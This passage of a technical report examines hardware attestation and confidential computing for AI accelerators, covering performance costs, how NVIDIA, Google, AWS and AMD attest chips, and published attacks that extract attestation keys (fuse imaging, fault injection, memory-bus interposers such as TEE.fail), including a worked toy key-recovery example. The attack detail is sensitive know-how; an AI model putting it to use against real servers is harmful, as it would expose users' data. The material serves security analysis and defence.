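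The CPU, the GPU, any PCIe switch between them and the software must all support the standards. In 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed direct access as an option for Blackwell with compatible CPUs and software, but elsewhere in the same document they described it as a future feature. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of the driver still used only bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for link encryption and device authentication with version 6.19 in February 2026. In June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support had not yet shipped for their system, which used driver version 595.

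Until it does, confidential GPUs in different servers also exchange data slowly. Ordinary GPUs can send data straight to a network card, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go through the CPU at both ends.

### What it costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid give the most detailed overhead figures for Blackwell. They are independent of NVIDIA, but they work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead. They compared runs with and without confidential mode on one server with eight B200s, and they published their unfavourable results too.

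| Workload on B200s | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software, ten request shapes | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Four GPUs, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, 2,048-token answers | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| Eight GPUs, 256-token answers | 14.4% |
| One GPU, unpatched software | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 11% to 13%, or 24% in one low-precision format |

The figures for answering prompts are losses in throughput, and those for training are increases in the time per step. A token is a word or part of a word.

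The computation runs at almost full speed, since the GPU works on unencrypted data. The slowdown comes from communication between the CPU and GPU. Each command the CPU sends to the GPU takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which adds 185 × 12.25 microseconds, or about 2.3 milliseconds. The measured time per step rose by the same amount, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Software that bundles many commands into one avoids most of this delay.

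The 34% to 39% loss has another cause. The serving program SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program, so the GPU sits idle. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread removes almost all of the loss. Schambach and colleagues measured overheads of 35% to 63% on an H200 with a small model and short answers, so a customer who installs standard software may well see losses of that size.

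With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink adds overhead that patches can't remove. It mainly slows the stage in which the model reads the prompt, so requests with long prompts and short answers slow down the most. It slows training throughout, because training constantly exchanges data between GPUs.

NVIDIA's own test used a newer GPU, the B300, and a different model. In the introduction to its results, NVIDIA puts performance at "up to 98%" of normal. Its table shows losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging about 3.9%, with losses above 2% in 12 of the 14 settings. The two sets of results agree well where they overlap. With 32 simultaneous requests and 1,024-token prompts and answers, NVIDIA measured a loss of 6.3%, and Asad and Grunseid measured 5.2% and 7.0% in two runs. About 5% is therefore a reasonable loss for a buyer to plan for on patched software, with 1% to 3% applying to long answers.

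Encryption also makes loading a model slower. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second from the VM to the GPU, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 without encryption. At those speeds, a 100-gigabyte model would take 10 to 29 seconds to load instead of 2. The model loads once per start, so the delay matters little for a service that runs for weeks.

### What customers of an AI service can check

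A customer who rents a confidential VM with a GPU can check the most. Google Cloud offered such machines with H100s in a private preview in 2025, and CENSUS used them for the procedure above. CENSUS obtained both reports, compared the measurements itself and only then uploaded its work. Intel's combined check of CPU and GPU didn't yet work on Google's machines, so CENSUS also had to link the two reports itself. A driver newer than the recommended one crashed the VM.

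Most people use AI through a finished service and never interact with the VM directly. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes how Confidential.ai's platform uses attestation in such a service. A central verification service, itself in a trusted execution environment, checks the CPU and GPU evidence of every server in the cluster and issues certificates only to those that pass. The customer's software checks the attestation of the cluster's entry point and confirms that the encrypted connection ends inside it. Customers can also encrypt a request so that only the attested servers can read it.

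This is practical for a service with hundreds of GPUs, because customers don't have to check each one. But they see the GPUs' evidence only through the verification service, so they have to trust its software to apply the right rules. They can check that software's measurement, but this helps only if someone they trust has examined the code that was measured.

Asad and colleagues also assume that whoever houses the machines won't attack them physically. In a public cloud, that is usually the company whose administrators the system is meant to keep out. The protection depends heavily on this assumption, because researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from CPUs of the kind these services use, as a later section explains.

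## Do other AI accelerators prove their identity the same way?

An H100 signs its attestation reports with a key inside the GPU, so a user can check the GPU directly. Other systems often keep the key in a separate component. Google puts a security chip called Titan in its data-centre machines, including those with TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses Nitro, a set of cards and chips that controls each server, to attest machines with its Trainium AI chips. NVIDIA, which makes the H100, also uses separate security chips for the switches that connect the GPUs in its GB200 racks.

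| Chip | Where the signing key is | Can a customer check the evidence? | Does it cover the chip itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | In the GPU | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA GB200 switch chip | In a security chip beside it | Only with access to the management network | Its firmware, but not its identity |
| Google TPU | In Titan, for the machine as a whole | Google's own servers check it | Unclear |
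| AWS Trainium2 | In the Nitro system | Yes, for the virtual machine | No |

### NVIDIA's rack switches

The GPUs in a GB200 rack exchange data through switch trays. Each tray contains two switch chips, a server processor, a baseboard management controller for remote administration, and an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists the evidence for each part. Five external roots of trust, which are separate security chips, report on the firmware of the switch chips, processor, controller and FPGA. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) reports on the operating system's bootloaders and some start-up settings.

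A switch's security chip hashes two copies of the switch's firmware, each stored in a separate flash memory, and signs the results with its own key. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* says that only NVIDIA can certify this key. The report has 64 slots, which NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* describes one by one. They include the component type, the firmware hashes, the rollback fuses and whether anyone has installed a debug token. They also include the security chip's serial number, but NVIDIA describes none of the 64 values as the switch chip's own identity.

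If an attacker replaced the switch chip with one that also sent copies of the traffic elsewhere, the tray would apparently still pass attestation. The flash memories would contain the same NVIDIA firmware, so the security chip would sign the same hashes with the same key. Few attackers could build a working substitute for a switch chip, however.

To prevent this, the manufacturer has to bind the two chips cryptographically. For example, it could give the switch chip its own private key and record the matching public key in the security chip at the factory. At each start, the security chip would send the switch a nonce and sign a report only if the reply verified against the recorded key. An external root of trust does not create this problem if the main chip also has a key. Some H100 boards have an external root of trust that checks firmware at start-up, but the GPU still signs its own reports.

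NVIDIA's newer switch chip, the NVLink 6, produces its own attestation report. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements*, the report contains two firmware identifiers that should match those in the chip's certificates, much as on the ConnectX network cards. A substitute would therefore need a key that NVIDIA had certified. Another genuine NVLink 6 chip would still pass unless the operator checked its key against a list of the chips that belong in the rack.

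### Collecting evidence from a whole rack

On the GB200 tray, the management controller gathers the five security chips' reports and passes them to the verifier. The chips sign their reports, so the controller can't alter them undetected. But one of NVIDIA's commands for requesting a report makes the nonce optional, and if the verifier omits it, the controller generates one. A compromised controller could then return an old report, so the verifier should always supply its own nonce.

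The controller can't supply the TPM's evidence, so the verifier has to get it through the tray's processor. Both routes use management connections and require a login. The data centre's operator has this access, but a customer who rents GPUs normally doesn't.

The reports can also fail for harmless reasons. After an update, the tray takes a few minutes to copy the new firmware to the second flash memory, and until then the two hashes differ. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* assumes that they match. It also provides a single set of reference values for both switch chips, so an operator who has updated only one will see a failure on the other. In either case, the operator should finish the update and request new reports before looking for tampering.

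Each device signs only for itself, so even if every report passes, nothing described so far shows that the devices are in the same rack. A certificate that listed all the keys in a tray would help. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* names authorities that issue "platform identity" certificates for switch trays in the newer Vera Rubin racks, but it gives only the authorities' names and fingerprints, so it doesn't show whether the certificates link a tray's parts to one another. The summary of an NVIDIA talk in the programme of the Confidential Compute Summit (2026) calls it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system.

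### Google's TPUs

Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes Titan as a low-power microcontroller that lets Google identify and measure the machines in its data centres. Like NVIDIA's external roots of trust, Titan controls access to the flash memory a machine boots from. It is therefore well placed to attest to the firmware, but it doesn't by itself prove which TPU is on the board.

Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture* describes a second layer, in which the open root-of-trust design Caliptra gives each chip package its own identity. A TPU containing Caliptra could sign attestations with its own key, which would make a swap detectable. InfoQ (2025) reports that Google extended the Titanium architecture to TPUs starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. Titanium has several components, so this doesn't establish that Trillium contains Caliptra.

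Google uses Trillium in Private AI Compute, a service that runs its large models on data from users' devices. The Hacker News (2025) and InfoQ say that an AMD-based TEE protects the CPU and TPU workloads. Google's more detailed diagram shows a front-end server running in an AMD SEV-SNP confidential VM. This server opens encrypted connections to other servers, including model servers on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform, which has Titan. AMD's technology encrypts the front-end server's main memory but can't protect data inside a TPU. Users depend on how Google has built and locked down the TPU platform to protect that data.

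Google adds a server to the service only after it passes attestation. Google calls this transitive trust, because the user trusts the front end, which trusts the servers behind it. Even a user who could check the front end would have to rely on Google to check the TPUs. Google also designs the TPUs and Titan and runs the data centre, so no outside party has to confirm that a TPU is genuine.

### AWS Trainium and Nitro

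AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains how a Nitro server starts:

1. The Nitro Controller, a card with its own processor, starts from its boot ROM and measures its early firmware. If the firmware has changed, the data needed for the next step stays encrypted, and AWS takes the server out of service.
2. Meanwhile, the Nitro Security Chip holds the server's main processors in reset.
3. The controller checks the main board's firmware and then tells the security chip to release the processors.
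4. The controller loads the hypervisor, which gives each virtual machine its memory, processor time and accelerators.

The root of trust is therefore in AWS's card, not in the Trainium chip.

Customers couldn't check any of this until AWS (2025) introduced attestation for its virtual machines. A customer builds a disk image and gets a reference measurement for it. Nitro gives each virtual machine a TPM, which records the software the machine starts. The hypervisor signs these records, and AWS's key-management service can release a decryption key only to machines that match the reference. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists machines with Trainium2 chips but not those with first- or third-generation Trainium chips.

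The signed document describes the virtual machine and not the accelerator. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists registers for the virtual machine's firmware, bootloader, security settings and operating system, but none for a Trainium chip or its firmware. A customer can confirm that the approved software is running, but has to trust that the hypervisor attached a genuine Trainium2 in a sound state. AWS also keeps the two registers for its own early boot code constant, so that it can update the code without breaking customers' rules. Customers therefore can't tell which version of that code is running.

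Customers who don't want to use AWS's key service can check the document against AWS's published root certificate. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* tells them to turn off certificate revocation list checking and to confirm that every certificate is within its validity period. For NVIDIA's GPUs, a verifier does have to check for revocation. The nonce is optional in AWS's document too, but a customer should include one.

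AWS makes broader promises about its accelerators. Rama (2024) reported that AWS planned an "end-to-end encrypted flow" for Trainium2. Wilson (2026), an AWS engineer, says in the slides *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that Nitro enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators "by design". Wilson also describes 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof for the part of Nitro that isolates virtual machines from one another. The proof is strong evidence that one customer's machine can't read another's memory, but it doesn't show which accelerator the machine has.

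*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, is more critical. Its author works at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs. The post argues that Nitro isn't a hardware TEE in Intel's or AMD's sense, and that it gives no protection against an AWS insider with physical access. It still prefers Nitro's attestation to the other big clouds' for its simplicity, since a verifier has to follow only one chain of signatures, which leads to AWS. The drawback for a Trainium user is that the same company designs the chip, operates the server and signs the evidence.

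### AMD, Apple and Graphcore

AMD's server processors use a feature called SEV-TIO to admit other devices to a confidential VM. AMD says the VM can securely retrieve a device's identity and configuration before trusting the device. The device has to supply that identity, so SEV-TIO doesn't establish whether AMD's own Instinct data-centre GPUs contain a certified key. Wang and colleagues include SEV-TIO among four industry designs in their survey, of which only the H100's is built for a particular accelerator.

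VentureBeat contrasts NVIDIA, which builds confidential computing into every component of its racks, with AMD, which emphasises open standards for connecting chips in its Helios rack. This difference in priorities doesn't show that AMD's Instinct GPUs lack identity keys. A buyer should ask AMD for the GPU's certificate chain, its reference values and a way to check revocation, because SEV-TIO support in the processor isn't enough to establish the GPU's identity.

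Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for AI requests that its devices send to servers, combines several companies' hardware when it runs on Google Cloud. Google Cloud lists Titan for the machine, Intel TDX for the processor and NVIDIA's confidential computing for the Blackwell GPUs. The GPUs have their own keys, so a verifier can check them directly. This benefits an iPhone's owner only if Apple's software checks the GPUs' evidence or passes it on. Apple's own servers use Apple's chips, so this arrangement doesn't apply to them.

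Wang and colleagues describe ITX, a 2023 research design for an AI chip from the British company Graphcore, as having encryption and attestation on the accelerator's side. They note that it works with any CPU, with or without a TEE, while 42 of the 51 designs in their survey rely on a TEE in the CPU. An H100 user has to trust the CPU's maker as well as NVIDIA. When a design like ITX is used with a CPU that has no TEE, the user must encrypt the data for the accelerator before it reaches the server. The user then doesn't have to trust the CPU's maker with the data, but ordinary software on the server can't process it.

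### Recognising a GPU by its timing

Many rented GPUs, especially consumer cards, offer customers no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes identifying such GPUs by small differences in how long their cores take to read memory.

A GPU's cores are arranged in groups called streaming multiprocessors. The RTX 5090, a consumer card, has 170 of them. Some groups are farther than others from a given piece of memory, so their reads take longer. The test program runs on one group at a time and measures how many clock cycles each read takes. The customer stores the resulting table of times for every group and memory location and compares it with later measurements.

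The table was very stable. Alpay and Alpay ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and measured the table about once a minute. A typical group's read time varied by only 0.09 cycles out of about 350. But this was a single run, so it doesn't show whether the table stays the same after months of ageing.

The evidence that the method can tell GPUs apart is much weaker. The paper reports 100% accuracy, but the test involved only two chips, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. For each of the 358 groups of cores, 170 on one chip and 188 on the other, Alpay and Alpay found the other group with the most similar timings and checked whether it was on the same chip. This was a fairly easy test because the two chips are different products with different amounts of cache. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for telling apart two chips of the same model.

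The paper doesn't report how often the method accepts the wrong GPU or rejects the right one, which matters in a large data centre. If the method confused two chips of the same model once in 1,000 comparisons, a provider with 10,000 chips of that model would have about 10 that could pass as any given chip. The paper's experiment used only two chips, which is too few to rule out that error rate.

Checking a GPU's model seems easier than identifying an individual chip. Alpay and Alpay read a large part of each GPU's memory and found that the cores of an H200 fall into two sets of 66 groups and those of a B200 into two sets of 74. On both, reads from the other half took about 30 cycles longer. An older V100 showed no such split. A customer could use these patterns to catch a provider who charges for a B200 but supplies an H200, unless the provider fakes the results.

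The paper also uses network delays to check a GPU's rough location. In its first run, the method wrongly accepted Reykjavik as the location of a machine said to be in Sofia, although it rejected nine cities that were farther away. In two later runs with many more measuring points, it rejected all 11 false locations.

A timing fingerprint is weaker than a secret key mainly because the host can learn it. The customer's program runs on a machine that the host controls, so the host can take the same measurements and keep a copy. Suppose the stored times for three groups are 350.1, 352.4 and 348.9 cycles, and the customer accepts any time within 0.3 cycles of these. The host can add a little random noise and return 350.2, 352.3 and 348.9 without using that GPU. A new nonce doesn't help, because the host can send it back with the old numbers. An identity key doesn't have this weakness, because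 a chip's past answers don't reveal the key.

Alpay and Alpay protect their results with cryptographic hashes, but a host can also hash invented timings. They argue that a different GPU elsewhere couldn't reproduce the stored fingerprint, but they didn't test a host that makes up the timings.

The customer also needs a trustworthy first measurement. Unlike a manufacturer's certificate, a stored fingerprint shows only that today's GPU resembles the one measured earlier. If the provider supplied the wrong chip from the start, the customer would be comparing that chip with itself. The customer also can't reliably learn anything about the firmware from the timings. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that attestation is stronger wherever the hardware supports it. On a consumer card, their method could still catch a careless reseller who switches GPUs between sessions.

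## Can the secret keys be extracted?

A host can learn a GPU's timing fingerprint by measuring it, but to copy an identity key it must extract the key from the chip. Researchers have extracted attestation secrets from Intel's and AMD's server processors, in one case with less than $1,000 of equipment. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an extraction of an NVIDIA device identity key. The cost of an attack depends largely on whether the secret is in the fuses, in a security processor or in the server's main memory.

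### Reading the fuses

Blowing an eFuse leaves visible damage. *Defense-in-Depth* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) explains that an attacker with a chip-analysis laboratory can strip the chip down to the fuses and use a scanning electron microscope to see which have blown. Its images of a fuse in a 20-nanometre Qualcomm modem show the break in the metal.

Antifuses are harder to read this way because the damage is a tiny puncture in an insulating layer, which barely shows from above. Their makers sold them as high-security memory for that reason, but Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* that they can be read with a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument that scans a chip with charged atoms. The beam leaves charge on the surface, which drains away where there is a conducting path and builds up where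 there isn't, so punctured and intact antifuses differ in brightness in the resulting image.

A team at the security company IOActive targeted the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller from Raspberry Pi. IOActive's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025) estimates that an attacker with the chip and the right equipment could read its antifuses within days. Raspberry Pi had invited such attacks by offering a prize. Its *Security through transparency* reports that nobody claimed the prize by the first deadline, so the company doubled it to $20,000 and allowed a few more months. It then received four valid entries, all of which required physical access to the chip.

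An attacker can also read the key while the chip is using it, because the chip must first copy it from the fuses into ordinary memory cells. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a laser can scan these cells through the back of a working chip. In one technique, the laser warms each transistor slightly, and the chip's power consumption rises by an amount that depends on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1. In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues trained neural networks on scans of a chip whose keys they had chosen, then read unknown keys from other chips of the same model without knowing the layout. They put the cost of such a setup at around $100,000.

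The attack's training method needs a chip that the attacker can reload with many different keys. An accelerator's fused key can't be changed, so an attacker would need many chips or more manual work. The key also has to stay in place during the scan. Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design, erases its working copies of the key after use, which leaves less time for the scan, but an attacker who can stop the chip's clock can get around this.

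### When the fuses hold an encrypted secret

Some manufacturers encrypt the secret before programming it, so that an image of the fuses isn't enough to reveal it. Intel's experience shows how this protection can fail one layer at a time. In 2024, a researcher reported extracting a fused key for SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE, from a low-cost Gemini Lake processor. Intel (2024) replied that the key was still encrypted. In March 2025, Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* reported extracting a key that protects Intel's security fuses. A year later, a Positive Technologies researcher announced the extraction of the Global Wrapping Key, which Intel (2026) describes as the key that decrypts each device's SGX key.

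Intel says that the researchers had physical access and used flaws it had already addressed, some dating back to 2017, on machines without the latest fixes or the recommended write protection. It adds that the problem affects only Gemini Lake and its refresh, and not TDX, the technology behind Intel's confidential VMs. The finding is therefore weak evidence about current servers. But it shows that if a chip must also contain the decryption key, encrypting a fused secret only delays an attacker.

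An attacker who reads the fuses of a data-centre GPU would probably destroy the GPU and get the identity key of that one chip. The attack may still be worthwhile, because with the key and the chip's public certificates, the attacker can imitate that GPU in software on any number of machines until someone notices the duplicates or the manufacturer revokes the certificate.

### Attacks on the security processor

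An attacker can also get a secret by taking control of the processor that handles it. A fault attack disturbs a chip at the moment it makes a security check. For example, a very short drop in voltage can make the processor skip an instruction or compute a wrong result, so it may accept firmware with an invalid signature. *Security through Transparency*, a paper on the RP2350 contest, describes five attacks that used voltage, electromagnetic pulses or lasers to defeat the chip's secure boot despite its built-in defences against faults.

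AMD's server processors contain a small Arm processor, the AMD Secure Processor, which signs the attestation reports of confidential VMs. In 2021, Buhren and colleagues disturbed its voltage during start-up so that it accepted their own firmware. Shen and Qin (2026) write in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that the attackers could extract attestation secrets from three generations of AMD's processor design, Zen 1 to Zen 3. The attack usually requires opening the server's case.

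AMD had designed its newer attestation keys to survive a compromise of old firmware. The processor derives each version's secret from a fused root seed through the same kind of one-way chain that Caliptra uses for its storage keys, so an attacker who takes over old firmware can't compute a newer version's secret. The attackers got around this by giving their firmware the highest possible version number, 255. An attacker who has the secret for version 255 can compute the secrets for all lower-numbered versions, including those AMD hasn't released yet.

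Shen and Qin achieved the same result without opening the server. They used a two-stage attack on Milan, the first generation of AMD's EPYC server processors to support SEV-SNP.

Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the secure processor. Milan's boot ROM checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware but doesn't check the decrypted result. An attacker who interferes with the decryption key can therefore make a correctly signed file decrypt into something else. Shen and Qin could control only the first four bytes of the result, but that was enough for one instruction, a jump to code they had left elsewhere in the processor's memory. Finding a suitable key took a few minutes of computing on average.

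This gave them only the secret for the old firmware version they had attacked. To get the root seed, they used the fuse controller, which blocked reading the secret fuses but not blowing them. An attacker can blow one fuse and restart the chip. If the chip's attestation key changes, that bit was 0, and if the key stays the same, the fuse had already blown, so the bit was 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the original seed. Milan has error-correcting codes and a checksum that could have caught such changes, but AMD had left them off for these fuses.

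AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack on the fuses depends on the attack on the firmware, which exploits a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. But an attacker can always complete the firmware attack on Milan, because AMD can't change the boot ROM and Milan doesn't stop a host from reinstalling the old firmware. AMD's earlier fix gave newer firmware a new key, but stealing the root seed defeats that fix. The attacker needs to control only the host's software and firmware, a threat that confidential computing is meant to withstand. Shen and Qin found that AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs also check the decrypted firmware, so the firmware attack doesn't work on them.

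### NVIDIA's device identity key

No one has published an extraction of NVIDIA's key, but this is weak evidence that the key is hard to extract. NVIDIA documents little about the circuits involved, and outsiders disagree about which of the GPU's processors uses the key. Anyone who had stolen a key to use it would also have good reason to keep quiet, since publishing the theft would get the key revoked.

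The attack on Milan's fuses raises the question of whether the fuses that hold a Hopper GPU's identity key can be programmed after the GPU leaves the factory. Diagnostics can blow fuses on Hopper GPUs in the field to disable faulty memory, but NVIDIA hasn't published whether the hardware stops this mechanism from reaching the identity key's fuses.

So far, attackers have defeated GPU attestation without touching the GPU's key. They attacked the CPU beside it.

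### Why encrypted memory leaks

Intel's SGX and TDX handle their attestation keys in ordinary programs inside protected memory. The processor encrypts this memory, but an attacker can record the encrypted traffic with an interposer between a memory module and its socket. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes an attack that infers what a protected program is doing from the addresses on this connection, which the processor doesn't encrypt.

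The newer attacks use the encrypted data itself. Memory encryption on current servers is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees a ciphertext repeat knows that the value has repeated, and if they know what the value was the first time, they have in effect decrypted it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) notes that Intel's earlier SGX, on consumer chips, didn't have this weakness. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the earlier version mixed a new value into every write. Intel dropped this on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

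An example with small numbers shows how repeated ciphertexts can reveal a signing key. To sign, a program picks a secret random number k and processes it a few bits at a time, using a table of precomputed results. Suppose it takes two bits at a time, so the table has four entries, and the attacker has learned how each one looks when encrypted:

| Two bits of k | Ciphertext of the table entry |
|---|---|
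| 00 | 9c |
| 01 | 41 |
| 10 | e7 |
| 11 | 05 |

1. The program picks k = 13, which is 1101 in binary. It uses the entry for 11 and then the entry for 01.
2. The attacker sees 05 and then 41 on the memory connection, looks them up, and gets 1101, or 13.
3. The program publishes the signature s = (h + r × d) / k mod 23. Here h = 10 is the hash of the message, r = 8 is a public part of the signature, and d = 7 is the private key. The result is 21.
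4. The attacker knows everything in the formula except d, and rearranges it: d = (s × k − h) / r = (21 × 13 − 10) / 8 mod 23 = 10 / 8 mod 23. Dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 8 × 3 = 24 leaves a remainder of 1. So d = 30 mod 23 = 7.

The attacker never learns the memory encryption key. A real k has hundreds of bits, but one signature reveals all of them if the attacker sees every table lookup. Programmers often make signing code take the same time for every key, but that doesn't help here because the leak is in the values, not the timing.

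### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two attacks in the autumn of 2025 made this practical on servers with DDR4, the older of the two memory types now in use. One of them, WireTap, passively records encrypted traffic. The review *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that researchers used it to obtain a key for signing SGX attestation reports in under 45 minutes, at a cost of under $1,000. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks that use SGX to keep data secret from the people who run the machines. They joined the test network of one, Secret Network, with a forged report and received the seed from which the network derives its shared keys.

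Battering RAM is an active attack whose interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so that the host can reach protected data through the second address. The processor's access checks don't prevent this because they apply to addresses and can't detect the interposer's redirection. An earlier attack, BadRAM, created such duplicate addresses by making a memory module report twice its real size, which a check at start-up can catch. Shen and Qin point out that Battering RAM passes this check because it creates the duplicates only after the server has started.

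### TEE.fail

On 28 October 2025, Chuang and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5, the newer memory type. All servers with TDX use DDR5.

Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyser (an instrument for capturing digital signals) not designed for this purpose. Their equipment could monitor only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels. But they also controlled the operating system, as the threat model allows, so they could place the data they wanted on that channel and control when the protected program ran.

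They targeted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Each Intel server has one, which Intel certifies. An Intel program in protected memory uses the PCK to certify the key that signs the server's attestation reports. SGX and TDX both rely on this program, so anyone with a PCK can certify their own attestation key and sign reports for either technology.

The researchers recorded the program's encrypted memory traffic while it signed, and worked out the PCK much as in the example above. According to the review mentioned earlier, this took about 15 minutes. The server was fully patched, and Intel's verification gave it the highest status, "UpToDate". Chuang and colleagues believe this was the first complete extraction of an attestation key from a TDX machine with that status. They could then sign a TDX report containing any measurements they chose, on any computer. The review describes one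 forged report with nonsensical measurements that still passed Intel's verification as "UpToDate".

AMD's servers also encrypt memory deterministically, but their attestation key stays in the secure processor, so TEE.fail didn't extract it. TEE.fail instead extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running in a confidential VM on a Zen 5 processor. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop a device attached to the memory itself.

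### Passing GPU attestation without using the GPU's protection

Chuang and colleagues next attacked applications built with dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running programs in confidential VMs. Two of them, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, also used NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

The researchers forged the CPU's report with their stolen PCK, so the application appeared to run in a genuine, unmodified confidential VM but actually ran without any TEE protection. For the GPU, they presented an attestation from a different computer as their own. A real NVIDIA GPU had signed it with a key that NVIDIA had certified. Both checks passed, but the researchers could see everything the user sent.

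The TEE.fail attack didn't extract the GPU's fused key or forge its signature. Its method also has no direct equivalent for a data-centre GPU's own memory, which has no socket for an interposer. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. That fairly describes what users lose, but it can mislead readers about what failed.

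The failure was on the CPU side and in the connection between the two reports. The GPU's report doesn't identify the CPU or VM the GPU belongs to, so an attacker who can forge the CPU's report can succeed even if the GPU's key is perfectly secure. A signed link between the GPU and its server might have stopped this attack, but better protection for NVIDIA's fuses wouldn't have.

### Are physical attacks really out of scope?

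Intel's response to the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), says that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says they are also out of scope for SEV-SNP and that AMD plans no mitigations. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption with a microcode update, so existing servers will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

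This position is reasonable for a company that rents from a large cloud provider and worries mainly about hackers or dishonest administrators working remotely. The big providers have guards, cameras and biometric locks, and an intruder would have to open a running server's case, install a device and get away unnoticed. The company is less protected if it distrusts the provider itself, because the provider decides who may enter the building.

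The position doesn't suit cases where the attacker owns the machine. Many blockchain networks admit anyone who can present a valid attestation report, including someone with a server at home. A developer who sells a device containing an encrypted AI model faces the same problem, because the customer can open the device in private. The blog Unmitigated Risk points out that Intel designed SGX for copy protection on desktop computers, where the machine's owner was the expected attacker. For the server version, Intel gave up part of the memory protection that suited that purpose.

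NVIDIA counts interposers among the basic physical attacks that its confidential GPUs should withstand, and its GPUs encrypt their traffic over PCIe. But the prompt is in the server's main memory before it reaches the GPU, where Intel's or AMD's technology protects it. A buyer who relies on NVIDIA's threat model alone would expect protection against interposers that the CPU makers explicitly decline to provide.

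The networks don't seem to have found the out-of-scope argument sufficient. According to the review, every network that published a response to these attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so. Others are working on ways to prove who owns a server or where it is.

### What can be repaired after a leak

The options for recovery depend on which secret leaked.

| What leaked | Can the chip get a new key? | What the relying party must do |
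|---|---|---|
| A key derived for old firmware | Yes, by updating the firmware | Refuse the old version |
| Intel's PCK | Yes, but the same attack can extract the new one | Refuse the old key and keep attackers away from the server |
| A fused root seed or device identity key | No | Refuse the chip |

A firmware update replaces a stolen key that depends on the firmware, but the old key can still sign valid reports that list the old version. The update therefore protects only relying parties that refuse that version, and some can't do this in practice. PowerDVD, which plays copy-protected films, used SGX to protect the discs' decryption keys. According to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, it accepted outdated machines because its makers couldn't expect ordinary users to update their computers' firmware. The researchers extracted attestation keys from one such machine.

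**Factory reset.** The processor derives Intel's PCK from a fused root key, and the PCK changes when Intel updates the processor's security version. An owner can also do an SGX factory reset, which gives the server a new platform identifier. Sakurai suggests that organisations do this when they deploy a server, since anyone who had the machine earlier may have taken its keys. After a reset, someone with a copy of the old PCK can still forge reports under the old identifier. A relying party that accepts any server with a valid Intel certificate could still accept these reports unless Intel has revoked the old PCK's certificate, but one that keeps a list of current identifiers would reject them. Neither an update nor a reset helps if the attacker still has the server, because they can extract the new key with the same equipment.

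NVIDIA's verifier uses OCSP to check whether a certificate has been revoked, but revoking a stolen key's certificate helps only after someone discovers the theft. A server whose PCK has leaked through an interposer looks just like a healthy one and can keep its "UpToDate" status. Once the theft is discovered, someone still has to report the machine to the manufacturer, which may take time to act. Sakurai therefore proposes that organisations also issue their servers certificates that they can revoke themselves.

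Revocation is harder still when a flaw affects a whole generation. Any host with a Milan processor could have extracted its root seed, and a relying party can't tell which hosts have. AMD could revoke every Milan chip, but that would also shut out honest owners. If it doesn't, a user who distrusts the host has little reason to rely on a Milan chip's report.

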